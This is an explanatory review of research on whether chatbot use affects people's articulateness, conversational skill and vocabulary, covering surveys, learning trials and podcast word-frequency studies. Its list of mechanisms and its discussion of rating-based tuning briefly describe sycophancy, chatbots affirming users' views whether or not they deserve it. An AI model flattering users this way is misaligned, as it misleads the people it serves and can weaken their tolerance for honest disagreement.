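# Does talking with AI make people less articulate or less social?

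## What is feared, what is hoped, and how an effect could arise

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of text how to reply to what a person types or says. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known chatbot, in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have begun to ask whether talking with chatbots changes how people speak, write and get along with one another.

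The question combines three things that can change separately. One is articulateness, the ability to find words and order them, without help, so that another person understands what is meant in speech or writing. A graceful letter drafted by a chatbot therefore doesn't show how articulate its sender is. To measure articulateness, a researcher can seat two people on either side of a screen, have one describe an odd shape, and record how often the other picks the right shape from a set and how many words it took.

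Conversational skill is the ability to manage an exchange with another person, which includes taking turns, listening, asking questions, repairing misunderstandings and disagreeing. Some very articulate people are bad at it. One way to measure it is to record two strangers talking for ten minutes and count the questions each asks about something the other has just said.

A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, in this case when they talk or write to each other. Because a group holds it, testing one person's ability can't reveal it. Researchers can instead describe a case, such as a condolence note that a friend had a chatbot write, and ask a sample of people how acceptable they find it. They can ask again some years later to see whether the norm has changed. An office could start using AI for all its correspondence, and its staff could come to consider this polite,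 without any of them losing the ability to write a letter.

### The worry

Concern about technology's effect on conversation predates today's chatbots. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied digital culture for decades, raised it about phones and text messages. In *Reclaiming Conversation*, Turkle (2015) argued that people avoid face-to-face talk because a text or an email lets them get by without listening closely or revealing much about themselves. In Turkle's view, the awkward parts they avoid are the valuable ones. Quartz's *Saving the art of conversation in the age of the smartphone* summarises the argument. Pauses, interruptions and changes of subject give people time to think and react, and because nobody can predict when a conversation will become interesting, people who won't sit through "the boring bits" miss that moment. Turkle also holds that "the pathway to empathy is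 something you learn through conversation" (quoted in Christianity Today).

The philosopher Shannon Vallor offers an account of how such a loss would happen through deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. Sociologists had long debated whether machines deskilled workers. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) applied the idea to moral skills, with examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor thinks this loss would be serious because practical wisdom, the capacity to judge well what a situation calls for, depends on moral skills. Much conversation also depends on these skills, such as knowing when to be frank,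 hearing out a complaint, and making an apology that the other person can accept.

The worry about chatbots combines these two arguments. People learn to converse by practice, and much of the useful practice comes when things go slightly wrong, such as when a joke falls flat, a listener's eyes wander, or a friend says "that's not what I asked". A chatbot removes most of these moments because it replies at once, does not get bored, works out the intended meaning from half a sentence and seldom objects. It is also available at times when a person would otherwise have had to ring somebody up. On this view, people get less practice, and because the easier conversation is pleasant, they also seek less practice. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that once conversation becomes a service that is always available and reliably affirming, people find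 it harder to keep up relationships that demand patience, disagreement and accountability.

There is also reason to expect companies to build chatbots this way, because developers tune their models partly on people's ratings of single replies. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that these ratings measure satisfaction in the moment. A reply that soothes the user scores well, regardless of how years of such replies affect the user's friendships. Denton's team works at Google, so this criticism comes from within the industry. Both this paper and the one by Ghosh and colleagues argue from other people's studies and add no new measurements, so they are better read as careful statements of the hypothesis than as evidence for it.

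The argument also depends on three assumptions that need evidence. The first is that talking with a chatbot replaces talking with people, rather than something like a web search. The second is that the skill fades with disuse, which is far from obvious for an adult who has been speaking for forty years and still talks with family every day. A child who is still learning has less to fall back on. The third is that the ease of talking with a chatbot changes how people behave with each other. It may not, since many people are patient at work and short-tempered at home.

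### The reply

In the paper, Vallor also allowed that the same technologies could help people regain moral skills or acquire new ones, but judged that market and cultural forces were not pushing that way.

One hope is that people can use chatbots to practise difficult conversations. Someone who dreads asking for a pay rise can rehearse with a chatbot, do it badly, and try again with nothing at stake. Denton and colleagues, who list the dangers at length, accept that this kind of rehearsal can raise a person's confidence in the real conversation, and think it may help anxious people in particular. Chatbots may also help people become more articulate, because a vague request tends to get a useless answer, which shows the writer that the request was vague. That benefit probably shrinks as models get better at inferring what people mean.

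A knowledgeable AI also gives people more to talk about with others. Someone who has spent an evening asking it why the Ottoman navy declined can talk about that at dinner, and may ask a better question of a friend who studied history.

Turkle compares technology with a good face-to-face conversation, but late at night a chatbot may only be replacing television or lying awake, in which case no conversation is lost. The weak point in the hopeful case is that a chatbot is patient and well-informed, unlike most of the people one has to deal with. Rehearsing with it could be like practising tennis against a wall, which improves the stroke but does little for reading an opponent. Having more to say also does not make someone a better listener.

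### What people use chatbots for

People use chatbots mostly for things other than companionship. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, and used a language model to sort the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. By the end of that period, practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, made up roughly 29% of use, and writing and information-seeking made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. According to OpenAI, the same three uses still led in 2026.

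Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day. The sample also excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, and it covered only ChatGPT, not apps sold as artificial friends or partners. For most adults, though, there is little intimate talk with a machine through which harm could arise.

The writing figures matter more for articulateness. About two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied, rather than write something new. Writing fell from 36% of use to 24% in a year, but the number of writing requests still rose because total messages grew nearly sixfold.

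### What the public expects

Many Americans expect AI to harm relationships. In May 2026, Elon University surveyed 1,505 US adults, and 69% said AI will weaken the bonds between people, 33% of them "a lot" (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). A year earlier, in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 5% expected it to make them better. Among adults under 30, who use AI most, 58% expected people to get worse.

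People give quite different answers when asked about themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 6% thought chatbots helped their own relationships, 7% thought chatbots hurt them, and 35% saw no effect. Nearly all the rest did not use chatbots. Among the AI users in the Elon survey, 49% said AI had improved their written communication and 6% said it had worsened it. For social skills, 18% said AI had improved them and 9% said it had worsened them. In the same group, 24% said they had used AI to role-play a personal encounter in advance.

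People may overrate the harm to everyone else, or the harm may be still to come or hard to notice in oneself. The answers about writing have a further problem, since a person whose emails have improved because a chatbot polishes them would reasonably report better written communication, which is not articulateness as defined above. The exact percentages are also uncertain. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, while Gottfried and colleagues, three months earlier, found that only 49% ever used a chatbot.

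### The internet precedent

People had similar fears about the internet in the 1990s. *Internet paradox* (Kraut et al., 1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. This was a paradox because they used the internet largely to communicate, which should have been good for them.

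The same team's follow-up, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001), tracked 208 of the original respondents over three years and found that the negative effects had dissipated. In a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, the effects of internet use were generally positive. New users may have learned to use the internet sensibly, or it may have become more worthwhile as their friends and relatives joined.

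This is a good reason to distrust findings from the first year or two of any technology, and most research on chatbots comes from such a period. But chatbots differ from the internet of 1998 in an important way. The internet put people in touch with each other, and its social value grew as more people joined. A chatbot doesn't connect its user to another person, so if the internet's early harm faded because users could reach more people online, any harm from chatbots would not fade for the same reason.

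### How an effect could arise

The ways in which AI might change how people talk to each other include these:

- Offloading, which means handing a mental task such as choosing words to a tool, takes away practice, so that the ability fades or never forms.
- People pick up words and phrasings from AI text, much as two speakers drift towards each other's style during a conversation, a tendency that linguists call accommodation.
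- Curtness that people learn with machines carries over to other people, unless they keep a separate register, a way of speaking that they reserve for one kind of listener.
- Hours and confidences that people give to AI displace hours and confidences that they would have given to one another.
- Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm a user's views whether or not they deserve it, makes ordinary human disagreement feel harsh by comparison.
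- Rehearsal with AI makes people readier for conversations that they would otherwise have bungled or avoided.
- AI supplies facts, explanations and questions that people then bring to each other.
- AI-mediated communication, meaning messages between people that an AI system has suggested, edited or written, alters what a message tells its reader about the sender, even for readers who never touch a chatbot.

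Several of these can affect one person at once, in opposite directions. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may skip calling their brother that evening, but later have the courage to invite a colleague to lunch. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that chatbots have little effect or that substantial effects cancel out.

### How to read the studies

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use AI or not, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a reliable difference at the end must come from the assignment. In one trial, researchers took AI away from people for two weeks. Trials are the best guide to cause, but they tend to be short, and people told to use a chatbot every day may use it differently from people who chose to.

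A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people at intervals, as Kraut's team did. It can cover years of ordinary life and show which change came first. It cannot exclude some outside event, such as a divorce, that sends a person to a chatbot and makes that person lonely as well. (Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, but the results above are snapshots, because they do not track change in the same individuals.)

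A corpus study counts words or other features in a large body of text or recorded speech. It can date a shift in the language of millions of people to within months. But it usually cannot show which speakers used AI, or whether a speaker has absorbed a word or is reading out a script that a chatbot wrote. A change in word choice also does not by itself show that anyone has become more or less able to explain things.

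Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect. The commonest is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose observers rate conversational skill from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Group A has practised with a chatbot and group B has not. If the scores follow a bell curve, effects of 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations would look as follows.

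| | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Rank of an average member of A within group B | 54th percentile | 69th percentile |
| Chance that a random member of A outscores a random member of B | 53% | 64% |
| People needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect | about 1,570 | about 64 |

Nobody would notice an effect of 0.1 in a friend, but it could still matter across a billion users. An attentive acquaintance might notice an effect of 0.5. As the last row shows, a trial with 60 people in each group will usually miss a real effect of 0.1, which explains many null results.

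Surveys more often report β, the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people whose use of AI differs by one standard deviation. A β of 0.1 for loneliness means that the heavier users are a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier, after adjusting for whatever else the researchers measured. A β that is smaller than a *d* may still describe a relationship of about the same strength. With two groups of equal size and no adjustments, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to a β of only about 0.24.

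## Whether people lose the ability to find words when AI supplies them

Suppose someone has to tell a friend that they can't come to her wedding. They decide to give the reason, say they're sorry and perhaps offer to visit in the summer. They search their memory for words that suit the friendship, and choose "I'm gutted" over "I regret to inform you". They decide whether to put the bad news early or late. Then they read the message through and change it. *Moving Beyond Review* (2026), a classroom trial of an AI tool for reflective writing, uses the standard names for these stages: planning, translation (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing. Writers move back and forth between the stages, and often find out what they think only when a sentence comes out wrong.

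Speaking involves the same work, done much faster. A speaker has to find two or three words a second, and revises aloud ("no, what I mean is...").

How much of this work AI takes over depends on the request.

| | "Write it for me" | "Improve my draft" | "Ask me questions, then I'll write it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to say | Mostly AI | Person | Person, with prompting |
| Finding the words | AI | Person, then AI replaces some | Person |
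| Putting them in order | AI | Person, then AI rearranges | Person |
| Revising | Person, if anyone | AI | Person |

Most writing requests to ChatGPT are closer to the middle column because they start from text the user supplies, though the user didn't always write it.

A person who asks AI for a full draft still has to judge the wording, but recognising a good phrase is easier than producing one, just as reading a foreign language is easier than speaking it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) connects this kind of shortcut to "desirable difficulties", a finding from the psychology of learning. Practice that feels hard, because the learner has to recall, check and correct, often produces more durable learning than easy practice. If struggling to find a word is what makes it easier to find next time, people who let AI supply the word miss that practice.

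Fan separates people who are using a skill they already have from people who are still forming it. A 45-year-old solicitor who lets AI draft her emails still has to find words whenever she talks, but she might get rusty at things she does only in writing and only occasionally, such as a tactful refusal or a letter of condolence. A 14-year-old boy who has never written an apology may never learn how if AI writes his for him. The same person can be in both positions, since the solicitor is a beginner again when she has to write her first eulogy.

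### The brain-recording study

The best known evidence of harm is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They had 54 people write essays in three groups of 18, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine, and one using neither. Each group kept its method for three sessions, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The team used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another.

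The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity overall, felt the least ownership of their essays, and were the worst at quoting a sentence from an essay they had just handed in. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users did not fully catch up, and Kosmyna's team proposed that they had built up a "cognitive debt". Later papers cite this result without retesting it. *PAUSE* (2026) describes "lingering effects" when the ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that they remained less engaged without the tool. The claim that the effect lasts therefore rests on 18 people, only some of whom switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided.

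Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the study, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some of the study's comparisons by essay topic used only two to four essays per group. They also found that the study contradicts itself about the swapped session. According to the results section, the former ChatGPT users scored better on correct quotation, but according to the discussion, the other group did.

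Their objections to the brain data are more basic. Kosmyna's team counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not mean there was little brain activity. The ChatGPT group seems to have had more such connections than the unaided group in one frequency band. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy, wandering attention or lower motivation. The people in the fourth session were writing on topics they had already written about, and there was no comparison group that wrote on a familiar topic using its usual method.

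The quotation result is probably real, but a simple explanation is that people can't easily quote sentences they did not write. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group quoted as well as the unaided group did. This counts against the idea that any outside help gradually weakens people's abilities, but it fits the narrower idea that people remember wording they came up with themselves. None of these results measure articulateness. That would have required scoring how well the former ChatGPT users wrote on their own compared with similar people who had never used it.

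### Practising with AI, then writing without it

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch* (earlier titled *Learning not cheating*), ran that kind of test on a much larger scale and got the opposite result. In their first experiment, 2,238 adults edited a badly written cover letter and then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and "make reading easy". The researchers randomly assigned them to rewrite another letter with an AI tool, to rewrite it alone, or to skip practice. The tool instantly produced a version that followed the five principles. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI and with copy and paste disabled.

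People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone (*d* = 0.38), which would put the average member of the AI group at about the 65th percentile of the group that practised alone. A day later the gap was just as large. Yet the AI group had worked less, typing roughly a quarter as many keystrokes. When the team described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more.

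A second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with 49 professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. The editors gave each pupil a rewritten letter and personal comments. The AI group still did slightly better than the editors' pupils on the final unaided test (*d* = 0.20), and clearly better than people who had searched Google for examples and tips (*d* = 0.46).

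Lira and colleagues' last experiment helps explain why. During the practice phase, some participants only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten and typed nothing themselves. Afterwards, they wrote as well as those who had used the tool.

A principle like "make reading easy" is hard to act on because nearly everyone believes they already do it. After seeing a clumsy paragraph rewritten in half the words, with the main point first, a writer understands what the principle means and can do the same in their next letter. Apprentices learn from good work in the same way, and an AI tool can produce an example that fits whatever the learner is struggling with at that moment.

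There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. In the first experiment, people who had practised alone wrote no better the next day than people who had not practised, so four minutes of solitary practice is a weak comparison. The main score also measured how closely a letter followed the five principles, which the AI tool was meant to demonstrate. When human judges instead chose which of two letters deserved an interview, the improvement was small: they picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the solitary group 50% of the time.

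A more important limitation for the question of finding words is that participants always started with somebody else's bad letter. They had to cut, reorder and rephrase it, but never had to write one from scratch. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can teach people to revise, but provide little evidence about its effect on their ability to find words. Participants also used AI only once, and the follow-up was one day later, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge.

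### Writing from nothing a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, look more directly at what happens when someone has to write. They gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students could use AI in half of the computer labs but not in the others. About a week later, the students came back and wrote a second essay that they hadn't been told about. They had 20 minutes to answer a new question on the same topic, with no resources.

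The students who had been allowed to use AI wrote better unaided essays, by 0.24 standard deviations. The largest improvements were in style and clarity and in the use of evidence. This is the most encouraging result for articulateness so far, but it probably reflects greater knowledge more than greater verbal skill. People who understand a subject such as carbon capture explain it more clearly, and students with access spent somewhat less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked the AI for explanations. The result doesn't show that these students would also write better about unrelated subjects.

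The benefit also seems to depend on what students asked for. Contractor and Reyes used the ChatGPT logs to class 61% of the AI users as working with AI, 9% as having AI do the work, and most of the rest as doing both. Those who had AI do the work handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. However, that 9% is only six or seven students, who chose to work that way and may have been less interested from the start.

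The evidence on professionals is mixed. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor registered a trial of an AI assistant for drafting and criticising patent claims, where one imprecise word can lose a client the invention. According to Contractor and Reyes, access to the assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not that of junior ones, who are still forming the skill and whom one would most hope to see improve. Perhaps only the seniors could see why the AI's wording was better than their own. Lira and colleagues found no such split between strong and weak writers, but all of their participants had just had a lesson on what to look for.

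Early use of AI seems to have helped law students in a randomised trial that Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota describes in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode. Students who used AI at the start of a legal task, while pulling the materials together, did better at later stages even after the researchers took it away.

In another trial, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults dealt with a workplace problem by email, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant and asked everyone to summarise the root cause for a boss who had not yet read the email. This is a good test of whether people can explain what they have just sent under their own name. Contractor and Reyes report that participants with less education kept some of their gains from the assistant in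 this unaided follow-up.

### Why other skills fare worse

Outside writing, people often perform worse on their own after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Once the AI was removed, people who had used it did worse than people who had not, and gave up more readily. Fan puts the drop at about 0.42 standard deviations and notes that it was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that participants who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse afterwards, while those who put in more effort of their own improved more. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites three earlier experiments in different fields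 in which unrestricted help during practice lowered later scores.

Lira and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the answer to a maths problem often doesn't show how to reach it, while much of what makes a letter good is visible on the page. This seems right for structure, tone and length, but less convincing for finding words, because a finished letter doesn't show the phrases the writer tried and dropped. If so, AI examples should improve people's sense of what good prose looks like but do little to help them find words themselves, and a person could end up better at editing but slower at composing. The researchers didn't test these two skills separately in any of these trials.

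The trials also don't test whether people practice writing less once they have AI, which may be the main way they lose skill. Contractor and Reyes distinguish how much people learn in a fixed amount of time from how much time they spend. Their trial held time constant, and the cover-letter experiments gave everyone similar tasks. In ordinary life, AI is attractive because an email takes one minute instead of ten, and people usually spend the other nine minutes on something other than writing. Even if they learn more from an hour of writing with AI than from an hour without it, they could still get worse because they spend less time writing.

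Some evidence of this comes from schoolwork. Fan describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. No comparable record exists of how long people used to spend composing their own messages.

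### A month of judging news

Most of these studies lasted an hour or a week, but one experiment from the MIT Media Lab lasted a month. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to decide whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. At the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, each person judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

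Rani and colleagues measured this decline by comparing scores from the end of sessions, just after people had been talking to the chatbot. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, MIT's own account of the work by Conner-Simons, isn't quite right to describe it as a decline from before the study started. Scores from the beginning of each session are a better test of lasting loss, because people had then been away from the chatbot for two weeks. Those scores fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment also had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom or a run of harder items could account for some of the decline. The safest reading is that a month of use taught people nothing lasting about spotting fake news, and that they were less careful just after the chatbot had been doing the checking.

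Not much of this applies to finding words. Judging a headline means weighing evidence already on the screen, and the chatbot gave a verdict with reasons, whereas speaking and writing require people to produce the words themselves. People also talk throughout the day whether or not they use AI, but few regularly sort real headlines from fake ones. The drop in care right after using AI is more likely to carry over. Someone who has had a chatbot write ten emails may well write the eleventh carelessly but be back to normal by the next morning.

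The experiment hints at how a chatbot should behave. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse on fake items during the conversation and better on them afterwards. These correlations are exploratory and could have other causes. Danry, quoted by Conner-Simons, contrasts AI that "tells" with AI that "asks". When helping someone write, a chatbot that asks would say something like "what do you most want her to understand?" and leave the wording to the writer.

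### Borrowed lines for dates and difficult talks

Some people now use AI to find words for conversations as well as for essays and letters. Mehrotra (2026), in *The AI-hooked younger generation is sourcing chatbot help even for in-person talks*, reports that members of Generation Z, now mostly in their teens and twenties, increasingly use chatbots for help with dating, texting and even face-to-face conversations. In a Gallup survey that Lira and colleagues commissioned in October 2025, 28% of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used AI in the past month for personal matters such as life advice, and 45% had used it for writing.

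A chatbot can supply every line of a text exchange. The user pastes in each message they receive and picks one of three suggested replies. This removes nearly all the composing from the low-stakes chats where young people used to practise being funny or apologising. Handing over the work is much harder face to face. Someone can prepare an opening line or a way to end a relationship, but they have to find their own words once the other person says something unexpected. Using a chatbot to prepare for a live conversation is therefore more like rehearsing than having it speak for them, at least until people routinely wear earpieces or glasses that prompt them as they talk. Someone who has relied on a chatbot to be witty by text for two weeks may struggle when they meet the other person for dinner.

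The experts in Mehrotra's article warn that the habit could erode self-trust over time, which is different from losing the ability to find words. A person might be able to write "sorry, I was out of order last night" and still not send it without checking. The two problems look alike from the outside because the person doesn't speak up in either case. But lost confidence might return after a few messages that go well, whereas a skill that never formed would take much longer to build.

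*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) shows how researchers could study this. The study separated help with ideas from help with sentences, and writers reported how confident they felt about writing after each essay. Each person wrote two essays in one 100-minute session, so the design can't show what months of either kind of help would do. Liu's finding about giving up may also be relevant, because Liu thinks AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If the same thing happens with words, it would show up as people abandoning a difficult sentence halfway through and saying "never mind".

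### Which uses predict loss and which predict gain

Fan's leading explanation is that people keep their skill if they do the work and lose it if AI does it. Fan doesn't treat this as established, because the trials assigned people to different tools and not to different amounts of thinking. The cover-letter experiment also provides direct evidence against it, since the example-only group did no work and learned as much as anyone.

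The participants did have reasons to pay attention. They had just read a lesson, nearly all of them said they wanted to write better, and they were about to take a test with money at stake. Someone rushing through email at the end of the workday has none of these reasons. So people are most likely to lose skill when they spend months sending full AI drafts that they barely read, in a kind of writing they don't practise anywhere else. The danger is greatest for someone who never learned to do that kind of writing. People are most likely to gain skill when they write their own version first and look at what the AI changed, or when they ask it to explain a subject and then do the writing themselves. In both cases, they need to write the next piece without help to find out whether they learned anything.

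These trials tested essays, letters, puzzles and headlines, and none measured how well people talk. The closest was the question from the imaginary boss, but it lacked a real listener's interruptions and puzzled looks. There are reasons to expect AI to both help and harm speech less than writing. Speakers have no draft to compare with a better one, so they have less opportunity to learn the way people did with cover letters. But they also can't have AI speak for them, so they keep practising as long as they still have someone to talk to.

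## How AI's vocabulary enters human speech

People can pick up words from AI even when they don't use it to decide what to say, just as they pick them up from colleagues and television. Two people in conversation adapt to each other's way of speaking, mostly without realising it, which is called accommodation. If one person keeps saying "sofa", the other becomes less likely to say "couch", which helps them understand each other.

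In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs play several rounds of a game in which one player described baskets and the other had to pick them out. By the third round, one pair had settled on the name "scary rodent", which the guesser had helped to invent. Human pairs needed fewer and fewer words because they could rely on names they had already agreed on. When two AI models played together, the describer used around 450 words at the start and no fewer in later rounds.

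People can also keep using a borrowed word after the conversation ends. Someone who wants to examine a problem more closely could say "look into", "explore" or "delve into", and usually says whichever comes to mind first. Each time they hear or read a word, it becomes a little easier to retrieve, and after hundreds of encounters it may come to mind before the alternatives. Psycholinguists call this entrenchment, and *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI's words enter speech this way. ChatGPT has used certain words far more often than people do, so regular users met those words repeatedly. Levin Brinkmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people are also more likely to copy someone they see as knowledgeable or important.

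### Borrowing words during a chat

People seem to accommodate to a chatbot about as much as they do to each other. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed about 35,000 real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, and compared the English ones with two collections of conversations between people. The measure compares how often a reply contains a word after the other side has just used it with how often replies contain that word in general:

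score = P(reply contains the word, given that the previous message did) − P(reply contains the word)

If 5% of all replies contain the word "issue", but 19% of replies to a message containing "issue" do, the score is 0.14. A score of zero means one side's use of a word makes no difference to the other's. Blevins calculated scores for common nouns and for function words, which are small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not".

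| English conversations | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |
| ChatGPT replying to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |

Within individual chats, ChatGPT repeated its users' nouns about three times as readily as they repeated its nouns, and the imbalance appeared in all eight languages.

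The noun scores partly reflect people staying on the subject. Someone asking a second question about a lease will say "lease" again whoever is answering. That also happens in conversations between people, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than any one score. Blevins had only English conversations between people for comparison, and the chatbot was always GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The scores cover only the chat itself, so they can't show whether anyone uses the words later with a friend.

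### Which words count as AI's

To look for AI's words in human conversation, Yakura's team, based mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, first had to establish which words those were. They took about 18,000 scientific abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed and had three OpenAI models polish, improve or clarify them. For each word, they then compared the originals with the revised versions:

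GPT score = ln(odds that a revised text contains the word) − ln(odds that an original contains it)

The odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of texts that contain the word at least once. Nobody knows which models and instructions people use most, so the researchers calculated the score under 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

A word that the models neither add nor remove scores about zero. "Delve" scored above 4, meaning its odds of appearing rose more than fiftyfold. If one original abstract in 1,000 contained it, about one revised abstract in 20 would. "Underscore", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" all scored above 2.5, a rise of at least twelvefold.

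These words are useful for research because they aren't about AI. People have said "prompt" more since 2022 because they now write prompts, but they had no similar reason to say "meticulous" more often.

### What would have happened to "delve" anyway

A rise in "delve" after November 2022 would prove little by itself, since words come into fashion all the time. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how often people would have said it if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They used a method called synthetic control, which economists developed to judge policies that affect a single place. To study a tobacco law in California, for example, economists combined other states into an artificial California without the law. Yakura's team did the same with words:

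1. They calculated the share of podcast episodes each month that contained "delve", going back almost six years before ChatGPT's release.
2. They set aside the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because if people swap "explore" for "delve", ChatGPT has affected "explore" as well. They also set aside words that the models clearly overuse or underuse.
3. From the rest, they chose the 100 words whose popularity had risen and fallen most like that of "delve" before the release. They then found the weighted average of those words that best matched its history. In practice, only a handful of words carried any weight.
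4. They continued that average past November 2022 and compared it with how often people really said "delve".

Suppose that, based on the average, we would expect 5% of episodes in a given month to contain the word without ChatGPT, but 7.2% did. The word's use would then be 44% above this expected level, called the counterfactual.

The actual gap in science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, was also about 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. To check that the method doesn't produce such gaps by accident, the team repeated it for each of the 100 comparison words. None differed from its own weighted average as much as "delve" did.

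The researchers chose podcasts because people speaking spontaneously can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. They started with 1.4 million English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and kept those with at least two speakers taking turns. They then removed conversations that sounded scripted, using a classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, fillers and self-corrections. That left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk. The classifier agreed with human raters about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

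| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" in the last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across all subjects | 9% above | 35% below |

Sports podcasts showed no rise, and in the earlier period "delve" was 7% below its counterfactual. This roughly fits the idea that the word spread from people who read a lot of AI text, although the education result narrowly missed statistical significance.

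### Other words, and a smaller study

To check whether "delve" was a fluke, Yakura's team ran the same analysis on 3,535 words. Among the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose after ChatGPT's release and 8 fell. Counting only the clear changes, 13 rose and 2 fell. At its peak, use of the typical word in this group was about 50% above the estimated level without ChatGPT. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up after "delve" had fallen back. The team also reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, and found no such acceleration after any of those dates.

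In a smaller and simpler test, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 1,326 episodes of unscripted science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, with equal numbers from each show. As a group, 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI became moderately more common, while their synonyms barely changed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial", which also have a reputation as AI words, became less common.

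In this study, the use of "delve" rose 47%, almost the same increase as in Yakura's science podcasts, but the rise was not statistically significant. The word is so rare that it appeared only about 80 times in 22 million words of talk. One show, Lex Fridman's, also supplied about a quarter of those 22 million words, so a few talkative guests could affect the result.

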